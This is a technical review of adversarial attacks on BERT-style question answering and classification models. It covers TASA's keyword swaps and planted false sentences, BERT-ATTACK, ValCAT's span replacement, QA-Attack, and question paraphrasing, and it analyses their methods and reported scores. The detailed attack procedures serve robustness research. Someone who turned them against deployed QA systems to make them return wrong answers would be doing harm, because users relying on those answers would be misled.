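One published example uses a SQuAD passage about Nikola Tesla's return to his birthplace in 1873, when he fell ill with cholera. His father promised to send him to the best engineering school if he recovered. The same sentence adds in brackets that "his father had originally wanted him to enter the priesthood". The question is "What did Tesla's father originally want him to do?", and the gold answer is "enter the priesthood".

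TASA first tries to replace pronouns with the names they stand for, so that later steps have a name to change. In a sentence about "his" patented motor, for instance, "his" would become "Nikola Tesla's". This step barely changes BERT's EM under attack, which is 40.06 with it and 39.95 without it, but it lets TASA produce slightly more attacked passages.

TASA then finds the answer sentence and lists its keywords. A keyword is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb outside the gold answer that has the same dictionary form as a word in the question, so "wanted" matches "want". The keywords in the Tesla sentence are "father", "originally" and "wanted". TASA ranks them by importance score, though a random order works almost as well.

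Next, TASA replaces the keywords one at a time with synonyms from WordNet and from PPDB 2.0, a database of paraphrases, and adjusts their endings to fit. The attack is stronger with both sources than with either alone. BERT's EM under attack is 40.06 with both, 43.19 with only WordNet and 45.08 with only PPDB.

With several keywords and several synonyms for each, there are too many combinations to try. TASA uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial results after every step and discards the others. The effect score decides which ones are best. For a reworded sentence s, it is

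E(s) = p(a | c, q) − p(a | c with s in place of the answer sentence, q).

The effect score uses the same symbols and subtraction as the importance score, but it measures the damage from an actual replacement instead of a mask.

This example uses invented numbers and keeps two sentences at each step, whereas TASA keeps five. Suppose BERT initially gives the gold answer a probability of 0.90. Replacing "wanted" with "required" lowers it to 0.78, with "desired" to 0.84, and with "wished" to 0.87. The effect scores are these drops of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.03, so the search keeps the sentences with "required" and "desired". It then replaces "father" in both.

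| Replacements | Probability of the gold answer | Effect score |
|---|---|---|
| desired, dad | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| required, dad | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| desired, begetter | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| required, begetter | 0.73 | 0.17 |

The best pair contains "desired", which was second best on its own, so a search that kept only one sentence at a time would have discarded it.

The search stops when every sentence it has kept has an effect score of at least 0.2, when it runs out of keywords, or after five replacements. In the invented example, the two kept sentences score 0.26 and 0.21, so TASA would leave "originally" unchanged. BERT may well still give the right answer, because a fall from 0.90 to 0.69 does not necessarily rank another span above it. Rewording is meant to weaken the gold answer so that a span in the false copy can outscore it.

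Before that, TASA applies two filters to the surviving sentences. One is a question answering model that can return "no answer". If the model finds the question unanswerable with the reworded sentence in place, TASA drops the sentence. For SQuAD, this model is RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, trained on SQuAD 2.0. It recognised 81.80% of the unanswerable questions in the SQuAD 2.0 development set, so it would probably miss a fair number of rewordings that make the question unanswerable. It also checks only that the passage contains some answer, which need not be the gold one. And if RoBERTa relies on keywords as BERT does, it may reject synonyms that a person would accept, which make the best attacks.

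The second filter combines closeness in meaning with fluency:

U(s) = similarity(s, original) − perplexity(s) / perplexity(original).

TASA measures similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns sentences into vectors. The similarity is close to 1 for sentences with nearly the same meaning. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, here a small version of GPT-2. An unchanged sentence scores 1 − 1 = 0, and TASA keeps any rewording that scores at least −2.

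That threshold is lenient. A rewording with a similarity of 0.9 passes even if its perplexity is 2.9 times the original's. A sentence as fluent as the original but with no similarity to it would score 0 − 1 = −1 and also pass. In practice, preserving the meaning depends on the synonym lists and the answerability check, and this filter mostly removes very clumsy English. Turning the filter off lowers BERT's EM only slightly further, to 38.70.

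In the Tesla passage, TASA changed all three keywords. The bracketed remark became "his dad had in the beginning required him to enter the priesthood". "Required" is stronger than "wanted", but a reader would still give the gold answer.

### Making the false copy

TASA builds the false copy from the original answer sentence, keeping its keywords. It replaces names and nouns that are neither keywords nor part of the gold answer with random ones of the same type from the dataset. It tries 20 candidates for each word and again keeps the five best results. TASA scores each candidate copy with one of the reworded passages, so the effect score measures the damage from both edits. It then replaces the content words of the gold answer with random words of the same kind, and adds the most damaging copy to the end of the reworded passage it was scored with.

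For the Tesla question, TASA replaced "Tesla" with "The Bureau of Near Eastern Affairs", presumably because the tagging software labelled Tesla as an organisation. It also replaced "enter the priesthood" with "sadden the businessman". The copy therefore describes a government bureau whose "father had originally wanted him to sadden the businessman", and BERT answered "sadden the businessman".

In this case, BERT took its answer from the false sentence, which had the wrong name but the exact keywords, instead of the true sentence, which had the right name but synonyms for three keywords. The search had picked this false copy because it harmed BERT's prediction the most, so this one example can't show how BERT usually weighs a name against a keyword.

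Unlike AddSent, TASA has no human check for contradictions. Its two filters apply only to the rewording, on the grounds that an added sentence doesn't affect the gold answer. That holds if the copy changes the word that matters, but TASA could change an incidental noun instead, and the copy might then contradict the passage. In the Tesla copy, for example, "school" and "illness" were eligible for replacement, though neither was replaced. People who checked a sample of TASA's SQuAD passages found that the gold answer was still correct in 79.1% of cases.

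TASA can't always make both edits. It can't reword an answer sentence that has no keywords, or make a false copy of one that has no other names or nouns to change. Of the SQuAD passages made to mislead BERT, 50.2% contain both edits, 40.9% only the false copy and 8.9% only the rewording. BERT's EM was 22.75 on passages with both.

### Results on five datasets

Cao and colleagues attacked BERT-base and SpanBERT-large on SQuAD 1.1 and four other datasets. SpanBERT is a BERT variant whose pretraining hides runs of adjacent words instead of scattered ones. NewsQA has questions about news articles, Natural Questions uses real search engine queries, HotpotQA asks questions that require combining facts, and TriviaQA pairs trivia questions with documents that contain the answer. Each pair of scores in the table gives the results before and after the attack, and passage length is the average number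 of tokens.

| Dataset | Passage length | BERT EM | BERT F1 | SpanBERT EM | SpanBERT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 137 | 80.91 → 40.06 | 88.23 → 50.87 | 88.25 → 54.18 | 94.00 → 65.50 |
| Natural Questions | 153 | 67.39 → 43.23 | 79.28 → 55.32 | 71.74 → 51.08 | 83.12 → 64.84 |
| HotpotQA | 232 | 56.89 → 27.01 | 75.70 → 39.10 | 63.29 → 44.18 | 81.60 → 60.50 |
| NewsQA | 599 | 51.57 → 39.62 | 65.57 → 53.46 | 58.78 → 49.96 | 73.81 → 64.93 |
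| TriviaQA | 784 | 58.61 → 51.50 | 65.42 → 54.23 | 67.51 → 63.86 | 74.38 → 69.97 |

On SQuAD, BERT lost half of its exact matches. BiDAF fell from 65.72 to 37.96 EM, so BERT's lead over it shrank from 15 points to about two. SpanBERT lost fewer points than BERT on every dataset, but SpanBERT-large has twice as many layers as BERT-base, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from its training and how much from its size.

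The scores before the attack cover all development questions, while those after it cover only questions for which TASA produced an attacked passage. This makes little difference on SQuAD, where TASA produced passages for 9,559 of the 10,570 questions. Even if BERT had originally answered the other 1,011 correctly, its EM on the 9,559 would have been 78.9, and the attack would still have lowered it by almost 39 points.

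On NewsQA the gap is much larger, with 2,860 passages for 4,212 questions. If BERT had originally answered all the missing questions correctly, its original EM on the attacked questions would have been only 28.7, lower than its score after the attack. Nothing suggests that the missing questions were that easy, but the 12-point drop on NewsQA is still much less certain than the 41-point drop on SQuAD.

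BERT lost the smallest share of its exact matches on the two datasets with the longest passages, 12% on TriviaQA and 23% on NewsQA. Cao and colleagues attribute this to TASA changing at most a handful of words and adding one sentence, which together make up a smaller part of a long passage. They also suggest that each token receives less attention when a passage has more tokens. Length isn't the only factor, however, since BERT lost 53% of its exact matches on HotpotQA but 36% on Natural Questions, whose passages are shorter.

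Another possible reason is that a long document may mention the gold answer several times, and TASA rewords only one of those sentences. If BERT extracts the same words from another sentence, they still count as correct because the scorer compares only the text of the answers. This seems especially likely with TriviaQA, where no annotator marked which sentence in a document is the source of the answer.

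BERT's input limit, 384 tokens in these experiments, may also matter because the average NewsQA or TriviaQA passage would have to be split. If the answer sentence and the false copy end up in separate pieces, BERT never processes them together, and it's hard to say whether that would help or hinder the attack.

### How often BERT gave the planted answer

Because a lower score doesn't show what BERT answered instead, Cao and colleagues measured the word overlap (F1) between its predictions and the wrong answers planted in the false copies. As a baseline, they measured the same overlap for BERT's predictions on the unedited passages, where the planted answers did not appear. The baseline is above zero, probably because TASA replaces only the content words of the gold answer, so some small words can remain in the planted one.

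| Dataset | BERT, unedited | BERT, attacked | SpanBERT, unedited | SpanBERT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 15.08 | 39.19 | 16.06 | 33.20 |
| NewsQA | 14.40 | 20.95 | 16.54 | 20.92 |
| HotpotQA | 20.38 | 36.15 | 21.71 | 38.09 |

As a rough estimate, BERT gave the planted answer on about 28% of the attacked SQuAD passages, not the 39% that an overlap of 39.19 might suggest. The estimate assumes that on each passage BERT gave either exactly the planted answer or the kind of answer it had given before, which makes the share (39.19 − 15.08) / (100 − 15.08). The same calculation gives about 20% for HotpotQA and 8% for NewsQA.

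Cao and colleagues note that the overlaps are close to the falls in performance, and take this as confirmation that the false copies draw the model away from the gold answer. On SQuAD the overlap of 39 is close to the 37-point fall in F1, but the overlap was already 15 without an attack. The 24-point rise is the better comparison, and it leaves about a third of the loss unexplained.

Another of the paper's tests gives a somewhat lower estimate. When the false copy kept the gold answer, so that choosing it there counted as correct, BERT scored 68.91 F1 instead of 50.87. By that measure, the planted answers account for 18 of the 37 points lost. Many of BERT's mistakes under TASA must be of other kinds, such as choosing a wrong span elsewhere in the passage or including extra words with the gold answer.

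### Is it the keywords?

TASA's published examples only partly avoid the objection that the text is unlike anything in BERT's training, even though TASA swaps words instead of deleting them. In a passage about vaccination, "active immunity" became "alive immunity", and "in order to" became "in rank to". BERT may have answered wrongly because of the bad English rather than the missing keyword. On average, the damage to the text was moderate. Perplexity on SQuAD rose from 33.25 to 41.15, and an automatic checker found 2.98 grammatical errors per 100 tokens, compared with 2.39 before the attack.

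As written, TASA's algorithm rewords only the answer sentence, but all four published passages also contain edits to other sentences. In the Tesla passage, "returned" became "delivered" and "cholera" became "Asiatic cholera", although neither word is in the answer sentence or the question.

An example about Levi's Stadium is even harder to explain by keywords. The question is when the stadium opened, and TASA left the sentence with the gold answer, 2014, unchanged. In another sentence, which dates a meeting of team owners to May 21, 2013, it replaced "owners" with "possessors" and "voted" with "balloted". In the false copy, a door opened in "2 June 2013". BERT answered "May 21, 2013", which is neither the gold answer nor the planted one. The copy also lost the keyword "stadium", just as the copy in the vaccination passage lost "immunity".

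Four examples are too few to show how common such departures are, and the rest are hard to check. Cao and colleagues could add only some of the attacked passages to their code repository in June 2024, because the full set was on university servers that the maintainer could no longer access.

The false copy also doesn't isolate the effect of keywords, because it keeps most of the answer sentence's other words and its grammatical structure. Any of these might lead BERT to choose an answer from the copy. The deletion test suggests that structure matters less than shared content words, but that test relies on unnatural fragments.

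A fairer test would replace either the keywords or an equal number of other content words in the same answer sentences, using synonyms that people had judged equally good. If BERT's score fell much further when the keywords were replaced, neither bad English nor the number of edits could explain the difference. Cao and colleagues did not run that comparison. Their test of ranking also can't show whether replacing keywords hurts BERT more than replacing other content words, because it replaces only keywords, in either ranked or random order.

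## How ValCAT and QA-Attack rank and replace spans

TASA edits only the words that the answer sentence shares with the question. Most word-swapping attacks instead rank all the words by importance score and replace them in that order until the output changes. This method comes from attacks on text classifiers. BERT-ATTACK applies it to single words, ValCAT extends it to runs of up to three words, and QA-Attack applies it to question answering.

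### BERT-ATTACK: one word at a time

Li and colleagues tested BERT-ATTACK on text classification and natural language inference. In an inference task, the model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. MNLI is a large dataset of premise-hypothesis pairs.

The attack ranks the words by importance score and selects only a fixed percentage from the top, so that most of the text stays the same.

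Replacements come from a second BERT that has not been trained for the task. It was pretrained largely to predict hidden words, so it can propose the K most probable words at each position. BERT-ATTACK leaves the original word visible at this stage. Li and colleagues give the example "I like the cat", where a model that couldn't see "cat" might just as well propose "dog". Leaving every word visible also allows a single pass through the model to produce candidates for all positions.

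Rare words take more computation to replace because BERT splits them into pieces. Ten candidates for each of three pieces give 10³ = 1,000 combinations, and the attack keeps the ones that BERT scores as most likely in the sentence.

BERT-ATTACK then tries the candidates for the top-ranked word. If one of them changes the prediction, the attack ends. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word. On MNLI, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 85.1% to 7.9% when it edited the hypothesis and to 11.9% when it edited the premise. Hypotheses average 11 words, and the attack changed 8.8% of their words, or about one per hypothesis.

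Replacing a single word can also change the correct label. BERT often rates a word and its antonym as equally plausible in the same place, yet BERT-ATTACK removes antonyms only when it attacks sentiment classifiers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some replacements are antonyms or unrelated words. In one of their examples, the premise "Some rooms have balconies" becomes "Many rooms have balconies", and BERT no longer classifies it as contradicting the claim that all the rooms have balconies.

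Three people also labeled 100 original and 100 attacked texts from each of two datasets. On MNLI, their majority vote was correct for 90% of the originals but only 70% of the attacked texts. On film reviews, the figures were 91% and 85%. Some of BERT's apparent mistakes on MNLI must therefore come from edits that changed the right answer or made it unclear.

### ValCAT: replacing up to three words together

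Scoring one word at a time can miss words that support the same prediction. For example, suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.95 that a review containing "a dull, boring film" is negative.

| Masked words | Probability of "negative" | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| boring | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| dull, boring | 0.40 | 0.55 |

When two words support the same prediction, neither looks important alone, because the other is still there. *ValCAT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by scoring spans. The attack slides windows of one, two and three words along the text, replaces each window's contents with a token that stands for an unknown word, and records how much the prediction worsens. A text of n words has n + (n − 1) + (n − 2) = 3n − 3 such windows, so ranking a 100-word text takes 297 queries, instead of 100 when scoring single words. The windows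 still miss words that support the same prediction from different parts of the text.

ValCAT removes a span and fills the gap using T5, an encoder-decoder language model. The encoder reads the text on both sides of the gap, and the decoder writes the replacement word by word, so the replacement can differ in length from the original. For example, "awesome" can become "pretty good". ValCAT can also insert words before a span, changing "this interesting movie" to "this quite interesting movie".

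T5 isn't given the words it replaces, so its replacements can fit the context but change the meaning, as when "dog" replaces "cat". ValCAT therefore discards replacements that the Universal Sentence Encoder rates as too different from the original span. It also limits each replacement to at most two words more than the original and caps the share of words changed in the whole text. After editing a span, it removes all overlapping spans from the ranking.

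In one example, a news story begins "Lucent Technologies yesterday posted higher fiscal fourth-quarter earnings". ValCAT inserts "IT" before "Technologies" and replaces "yesterday posted" with "recently reported". BERT then classifies the story as science and technology instead of business.

Deng and colleagues compared several versions of the attack on Yelp reviews. The success rate is the share of attacks that changed BERT's prediction.

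| What the attack may edit | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 87.9% | 340 |
| Two-word spans | 86.1% | 325 |
| Three-word spans | 80.7% | 266 |
| Spans of one or two words | 91.7% | 431 |
| Spans of one to three words | 90.8% | 490 |
| All of these, plus insertions | 93.1% | 673 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 79.5% | 449 |

Most of ValCAT's advantage over BERT-ATTACK comes from replacing single words with phrases from T5. Even without ranking longer spans, this succeeds 8.4 points more often than BERT-ATTACK and uses fewer queries. Adding two-word spans raises the success rate another 3.8 points, but adding three-word spans lowers it slightly. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because replacing three-word spans reaches the cap on changed words sooner. Some of the 8.4-point gain may come from T5 generating better replacements than BERT, regardless of their length.

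### What must change for question answering

Deng and colleagues tested ValCAT on three classification datasets (AG News, Yelp and IMDB) and three inference datasets (SNLI, MNLI and QNLI), but not on extractive question answering. No paper seems to describe its attack on BERT question answering as "span-level". ValCAT comes closest because it explicitly takes spans as its unit, but it targets other tasks.

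Of the six, QNLI is the closest to question answering. It pairs questions from SQuAD with sentences from the passages, and the model predicts whether the sentence contains the answer. ValCAT lowered BERT's accuracy on it from 90.0% to 18.7% by editing the question and to 6.4% by editing the sentence. But if an edit removes the answer from the sentence, the correct label changes from yes to no, and BERT would be correct to predict no. The human evaluation covered only news topics, so it's unknown how often this happened.

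ValCAT would need to lower a different score to attack a model that extracts answers. A classifier gives each label one probability, while a question answering model gives each token a start score and an end score. One solution is to treat the probability of the gold answer's span as the probability of the correct label, and use it to decide when to stop. Cao and colleagues do this when they run TextFooler on BERT for comparison with TASA. ValCAT would also shift the span's position. If it replaces one word before the answer with three, the answer starts two places later, and an attacker who uses the old position will get the probability of the wrong words.

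Lowering the gold answer's probability is also an imperfect goal, and a better one is to narrow its lead over the most likely wrong span. With two labels, the model stops choosing the correct one once its probability falls below 0.5. A passage of 100 tokens has 5,050 possible spans, and the model can still choose the gold answer at a much lower probability if the rest is divided among many spans. Suppose one edit lowers the gold answer from 0.60 to 0.40 and leaves the most likely wrong span at 0.10, while another lowers the gold answer only to 0.45 but raises the wrong span to 0.43. A search based on the gold answer's probability would keep the first edit, although the second is much closer to changing the model's answer.

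Success also has to be defined carefully, because an answer can be partly right. Nizar and Kobren count an attack as successful if it lowers the answer's F1 at all, so one extra word in the answer is enough. Their search follows a stricter rule and continues until none of the top answers shares a word with the gold answer.

The gold answer must also remain correct, which is the harder requirement. ValCAT's edit to the Lucent example keeps the correct label in news topic classification, since the story is still about business. In question answering, however, the same edit would delete "yesterday", the answer to "When did Lucent post its earnings?" In another example, ValCAT changes "The air tasted like molten metal" to "The air tasted nothing like air", which would remove the answer to a question about the taste.

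An attacker can prevent this by excluding every window that touches the gold answer. In a 100-word passage with a two-word answer that isn't near either end, this removes nine of the 297 windows (two of one word, three of two words and four of three words). Changes to the surrounding words can still make the answer wrong, for example inserting "never" before "moved to Prague". TASA reduces this risk by taking synonyms from dictionaries and checking that the question still has an answer. Such checks would be even more necessary with T5, because T5 isn't limited to dictionary synonyms.

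### How QA-Attack chooses its words

*Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) introduces QA-Attack, which targets question answering. A different group developed BERT-ATTACK. QA-Attack edits only the passage and ranks its words in two ways.

QA-Attack takes its attention ranking from a T5 model that other researchers had trained for question answering. Attention weights determine how much each token contributes to the updated vectors of the other tokens. QA-Attack averages these weights over all layers and heads to get one score for each word in the passage. When the victim is BERT, the ranking therefore reflects T5's attention rather than BERT's.

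The deletion ranking is an importance score that uses logarithms:

I(x) = log p(a | c, q) − log p(a | c without x, q).

TASA subtracts probabilities, whereas this formula takes the log of their ratio, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.45 scores the same as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 (log 2, or about 0.69). The printed algorithm differs from the formula by taking the absolute value of the change, so it would also rank a word high if deleting it made the model more confident of its answer, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants.

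QA-Attack normalises both sets of scores and adds them. In this invented example, the attacker wants the top two words.

| Word | Attention | Deletion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| moved | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Tesla | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 1880 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| in | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

Deletion alone would select "moved" and "1880", attention alone would select "Tesla" and "in", and the sum selects "moved" and "Tesla".

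In its standard setting, QA-Attack targets the five top-ranked words. It masks each one and takes two suggested replacements from a BERT model. Li and colleagues call these suggestions synonyms, but the original word is hidden from the model, so it can only suggest words that fit the context, whether or not they have the same meaning. BERT-ATTACK leaves the original word visible to avoid this problem.

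The preprint does not make it entirely clear how many words the attack changes. In the printed algorithm, each candidate passage contains one replacement, and the attack returns the best candidate. But according to the text, the attack typically changes five words, and both of the preprint's examples contain exactly five changes, so the program probably makes all five together.

How QA-Attack selects the best candidate is also unclear. It adds up the raw scores of the words in the new answer, but BERT gives each token a start score and an end score, not a separate score for belonging to the answer.

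### Why the reported scores cannot be right

Li and colleagues report that QA-Attack reduced BERT-base's F1 on SQuAD 1.1 from 88.5 to 6.42, with an EM of 13.31. That would make swapping five words almost as damaging as AddAny, which had direct access to the model's probabilities and reduced BERT's F1 to 5.9 by adding nonsense to the passage.

These two scores are incompatible because average EM can't exceed average F1 under the standard definitions. The preprint defines EM in the usual way and describes F1 as a measure of how well the attacked answers match the reference answers, so neither definition explains the conflict. All six attacks in its comparison on BERT and SQuAD 1.1 have a higher EM than F1.

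The two columns may have been swapped, since another table gives 6.42 as BERT's EM. However, swapping them throughout would create a new error on SQuAD 2.0 by putting QA-Attack's EM (22.18) above its F1 (21.5). Alternatively, F1 may cover only the answers that were not exactly right. Including the exact answers would then give an overall F1 of 13.31 + 0.8669 × 6.42, or about 18.9, but nothing in the paper indicates such a calculation.

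The scores for earlier attacks also differ greatly from those Cao and colleagues obtained on the same dataset with the same size of BERT.

| Attack | EM in QA-Attack's tests | F1 in QA-Attack's tests | EM in TASA's tests | F1 in TASA's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 37.28 | 23.04 | 67.18 | 78.18 |
| T3 | 16.11 | 8.79 | 71.63 | 78.86 |
| TASA | 34.33 | 15.27 | 40.06 | 50.87 |

Some variation is normal when a second team reruns an attack. For instance, Deng and colleagues ran BERT-ATTACK on MNLI hypotheses under their own limits on similarity and changed words, and it left BERT's accuracy at 17.7% instead of 7.9%. The F1 gaps in the table are much larger, ranging from 36 to 70 points. T3's result is especially hard to believe. Both teams ran it as a black-box attack, yet Wang and colleagues, who invented T3, only got BERT down to 33.2 F1 even with full access to its weights.

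The journal version, *Deceiving question-answering models* by Li, Ni and colleagues, appeared online in *Neural Networks* in September 2025. It repeats the BERT scores for QA-Attack and TASA on SQuAD 1.1 without correction and adds two more attacks to the comparison, both of which have an EM above their F1 on that dataset.

The journal version adds tables on questions about medical records and financial reports, with T5 as the victim model. In these tables, each attack has identical EM and F1 scores. That could happen only if no inexact answer shared a word with the gold answer, which is unlikely across eight attacks and two datasets.

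In the preprint, QA-Attack's results on yes/no questions were identical for BERT and LongT5, a version of T5 for long texts. The journal version has new LongT5 results for QA-Attack, but the LongT5 results for TextFooler and T3 still match their BERT results to two decimal places.

Both versions also conclude that larger BERT models resist the attack better, because F1 under attack rises from 5.67 for a two-layer BERT to 7.24 for a 24-layer one. However, the scores for an eight-layer BERT are identical to the main results for BERT-base, which has 12 layers, so one set is probably a copy of the other. The comparison also omits the smaller models' scores without an attack, so it can't show how much the attack lowered each model's scores.

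QA-Attack may well mislead BERT often, but these figures don't show how often, or whether it is stronger than TASA. Finding out would require rerunning both attacks on the same BERT model and scoring the answers with SQuAD's official script.

### An edit that changes the right answer

One of the preprint's two examples, the question "Who ruled the Duchy of Normandy?", raises a different problem. According to the passage, the Normans formed the duchy by treaty with the French crown, and it became a strong principality "under Richard I of Normandy", so the best answer is Richard I.

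QA-Attack changed "Richard I" to "William I", and the model answered "William I of Normandy", which is correct for the edited passage. The preprint lists "The French crown" as the model's original answer, so if the example is accurate, the model's answer went from wrong to right. The attack failed by Nizar and Kobren's definition, which requires the edit to preserve the correct answer.

When "Richard" is masked, "William" is a likely replacement because it fits well before "I of Normandy", especially in a passage that also mentions William the Conqueror. Excluding the gold answer's words from editing, as TASA does, would have prevented this change. Other facts in the passage also change, such as the Normans having "invaded" the Kingdom of Sicily instead of founding it, but these changes don't affect the answer to this question.

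The preprint's other example is more convincing. The question is whether the film *The Strangers* was based on a true story, and according to the passage, real-life events "inspired" its director. QA-Attack changed "inspired" to "influenced" and "events" to "incidents", among other edits, and the model's answer switched from yes to no. A reader would still answer yes. But this is a yes/no question, which doesn't test whether a model can find an answer in the passage.

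Nobody measured how often QA-Attack's edits preserve the correct answer, so the share of edits like the one to Richard I is unknown. In the journal version, Li and colleagues write that human imperceptibility "is not a focus" of their work, and that earlier studies also evaluated attacks without people. That may be a fair reason not to test whether readers notice the edits, but the evaluation still needs to check whether the gold answer is correct after each edit. Without that check, a change in the model's answer can't be assumed to be a mistake.

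They report that the edited passages keep most of the original wording, with a word-overlap score (ROUGE) of 91.22 for the attack on BERT. ROUGE can't detect the problem because replacing "Richard" with "William" changes only one word.

### How much the ranking matters

Ranking words by importance takes about one query per word, so it is worth doing only if it makes the attack clearly stronger. Li and colleagues tested whether it does by changing the order in which BERT-ATTACK edits words on MNLI, where BERT's accuracy without an attack is 85.1%.

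| Order of editing | Accuracy under attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Random | 20.2% | 12.2% |
| Least important first | 27.2% | 15.0% |

Ranking helps, but the attack works without it. Replacing words in random order achieves 84% of the full attack's drop in accuracy (64.9 of 77.2 points), and reverse order achieves 75%. Many words matter in a sentence of about 11 words, and BERT-ATTACK tries a list of candidates for each. Replacements that change the correct label probably also help the attack work without ranking, since they can mislead the model or alter the right answer at almost any position.

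The benefit of ranking may also be smaller than it appears in the table. The top row's accuracy and share of changed words match the paper's main results for hypotheses, but its similarity score, 0.68, is the one for premises. If the other two rows come from premises, they should be compared with the premise accuracy of 11.9%, which reduces the advantage over a random order from 12.3 points to 8.3.

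For TASA, the difference is much smaller. BERT's EM under attack is 40.06 with ranked keywords and 41.44 with keywords in random order. The 1.38-point gap corresponds to about 132 of the 9,559 attacked passages.

This is probably because TASA chooses its words before ranking them. Order determines which words an attack edits only if there are more candidates than it can edit. BERT-ATTACK starts with the whole sentence and may change only a limited share of it, so with a bad order it can reach the limit by changing unimportant words. TASA starts with the keywords of a single sentence and may replace up to five. If there are three keywords, it edits the same three in any order unless the search stops early. The order can still affect which synonyms survive, but beam search keeps five versions of the sentence at each step, so an early mistake does less harm.

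Ranking also has no influence on the 40.9% of TASA's passages made to mislead BERT that contain only the false copy and no rewording. If the whole difference of 1.38 points comes from the other 59.1%, the difference on those passages is still small, at about 2.3 points (1.38 / 0.591).

Li and colleagues compare different rankings in their tests of QA-Attack. In the preprint, the sum of the attention and deletion scores works better than either score alone, whatever the number of target words. The journal version varies the weight of each score. The attack becomes slightly weaker with more weight on attention and much weaker with more weight on deletion, so Li and colleagues conclude that attention contributes more. If the victim in this test was T5, the attention scores had the advantage of coming from a closely related model, which they wouldn't have against BERT. Neither version includes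 a random order, so these tests can't show how much ranking improves the attack.

The words QA-Attack selects also fit poorly with the idea that BERT depends on keywords. On SQuAD 1.1, 34% of them are nouns, but 36% are pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions and other words outside the main classes. In Cao and colleagues' deletion test, removing the function words shared with the question lowered BERT's EM score by only about 5 points. Li and colleagues suggest that changing such words disrupts sentence structure. T5's attention may also simply fall on common words, and many of these edits may do little. The percentages count the words the attack chose, whether or not changing them misled the model.

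Choosing words by their overlap with the question may be more useful than ranking them. It requires no queries, and one comparison in Cao and colleagues' tests suggests it may also lower BERT's exact-match (EM) score more. TextFooler, which ranks the words of the whole passage, left BERT at 67.18 EM, while TASA's rewording without the false copy left it at 54.13. But the two attacks take their synonyms from different sources, and the scores cover different sets of passages, 7,919 for TextFooler and 5,646 for TASA's rewording. A direct test would give both methods the same passages, the same synonyms and the same number of edits.

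## How changes to the question mislead BERT or go unnoticed

TASA and QA-Attack edit the passage. An attacker can instead edit the question, which in SQuAD is usually only about a dozen tokens long. An edit that preserves the question's meaning tests for oversensitivity, while one that changes the meaning tests for undersensitivity.

### Light rewording

Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, tested models for oversensitivity with two sets of reworded SQuAD 1.1 questions. For the larger set, they trained a neural network that takes a question and a suggested word or phrase, and writes a paraphrase that should contain the suggestion. They trained it on about 350,000 pairs of similar questions from WikiAnswers and 280,000 examples from Quora.

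The suggestions for SQuAD came from PPDB, the paraphrase database that TASA also uses. Gan and Ng looked up every run of up to six words in a question and gave the network each paraphrase they found. In one question, for example, "incompatible with what" became "inconsistent with what". They then used an automatic similarity score to remove versions that had strayed from the original.

Two crowdworkers rated each of 3,000 reworded questions for meaning and fluency. They judged the meaning unchanged in 78.1% of cases. Gan and Ng kept only questions that both workers said meant the same as the original, and at most one version of each original, which left 1,062 questions. They did not select for fluency, so some of these questions may be clumsy.

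BERT's EM fell from 83.62 on the original questions to 79.85 on the reworded ones, and its F1 fell from 90.78 to 87.63. The EM drop is a net loss of 40 exact answers on 1,062 questions. BiDAF lost 3.96 EM points, about the same as BERT's 3.77, although BERT started 16 points higher.

These losses are small compared with those from the attacks on the passage, but Gan and Ng did not search for rewordings that would fool BERT. They wrote the set without querying any question answering model and made one attempt per question. The losses are closer to what an ordinary user might cause by phrasing a question differently.

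One of Gan and Ng's example questions asks which law of thermodynamics is "associated with" heat exchange in a closed system. A model correctly answered "Second law of thermodynamics". When "associated with" was changed to "related to", the model answered "nonconservative forces", the next phrase in the passage. Gan and Ng don't identify the model.

### Borrowing words from near a wrong answer

Gan and Ng wrote the 56 questions in the second set by hand. They searched SQuAD's development questions for passages containing a wrong candidate of the same type as the gold answer, such as another year when the answer was a year. If the words near that candidate were suitable, they used them to rewrite the question.

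Their published example uses a passage about *Doctor Who*. One sentence begins "826 Doctor Who instalments have been televised since 1963". According to a later sentence, the series was filmed in 1080i for HDTV starting with a 2009 special. The original question is "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?", and the answer is 2009. When the question is reworded as "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", the model answers 1963.

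The next table counts the exact words that each question shares with the two sentences, as far as Gan and Ng print them.

| | Shared with the 1963 sentence | Shared with the 2009 sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | Doctor, Who | in, HDTV |
| Reworded question | Doctor, Who, since, been, televised | in, HDTV |

The new question shares five words with the wrong sentence, up from two, and still shares two with the right one. It also drops "begin", which is close in meaning to "starting" in the 2009 sentence.

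As an invented example, suppose the original question gives "2009" a start score of 5.0 and an end score of 4.8, and gives "1963" scores of 3.6 and 3.5. The model answers "2009", because its total is 9.8 and the total for "1963" is 7.1. If the borrowed words raise both scores of "1963" by 1.3, its total becomes 9.7, which is still too low. If the loss of "begin" also lowers both scores of "2009" by 0.5, its total falls to 8.8 and the model answers "1963". The loss of "begin" would not be enough by itself either, because 8.8 is still higher than 7.1.

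A person would still answer 2009, because "in HDTV" rules out 1963. The model has to treat that phrase as a condition the answer must meet. If it treats it as one clue among several, the three new clues can outweigh it.

All three models that Gan and Ng tested did much worse on these questions. DrQA is another network from before BERT.

| | BiDAF | DrQA | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM, original | 75.00 | 71.43 | 82.14 |
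| EM, reworded | 30.36 | 39.29 | 57.14 |
| F1, original | 81.55 | 81.02 | 89.31 |
| F1, reworded | 38.30 | 48.94 | 63.18 |

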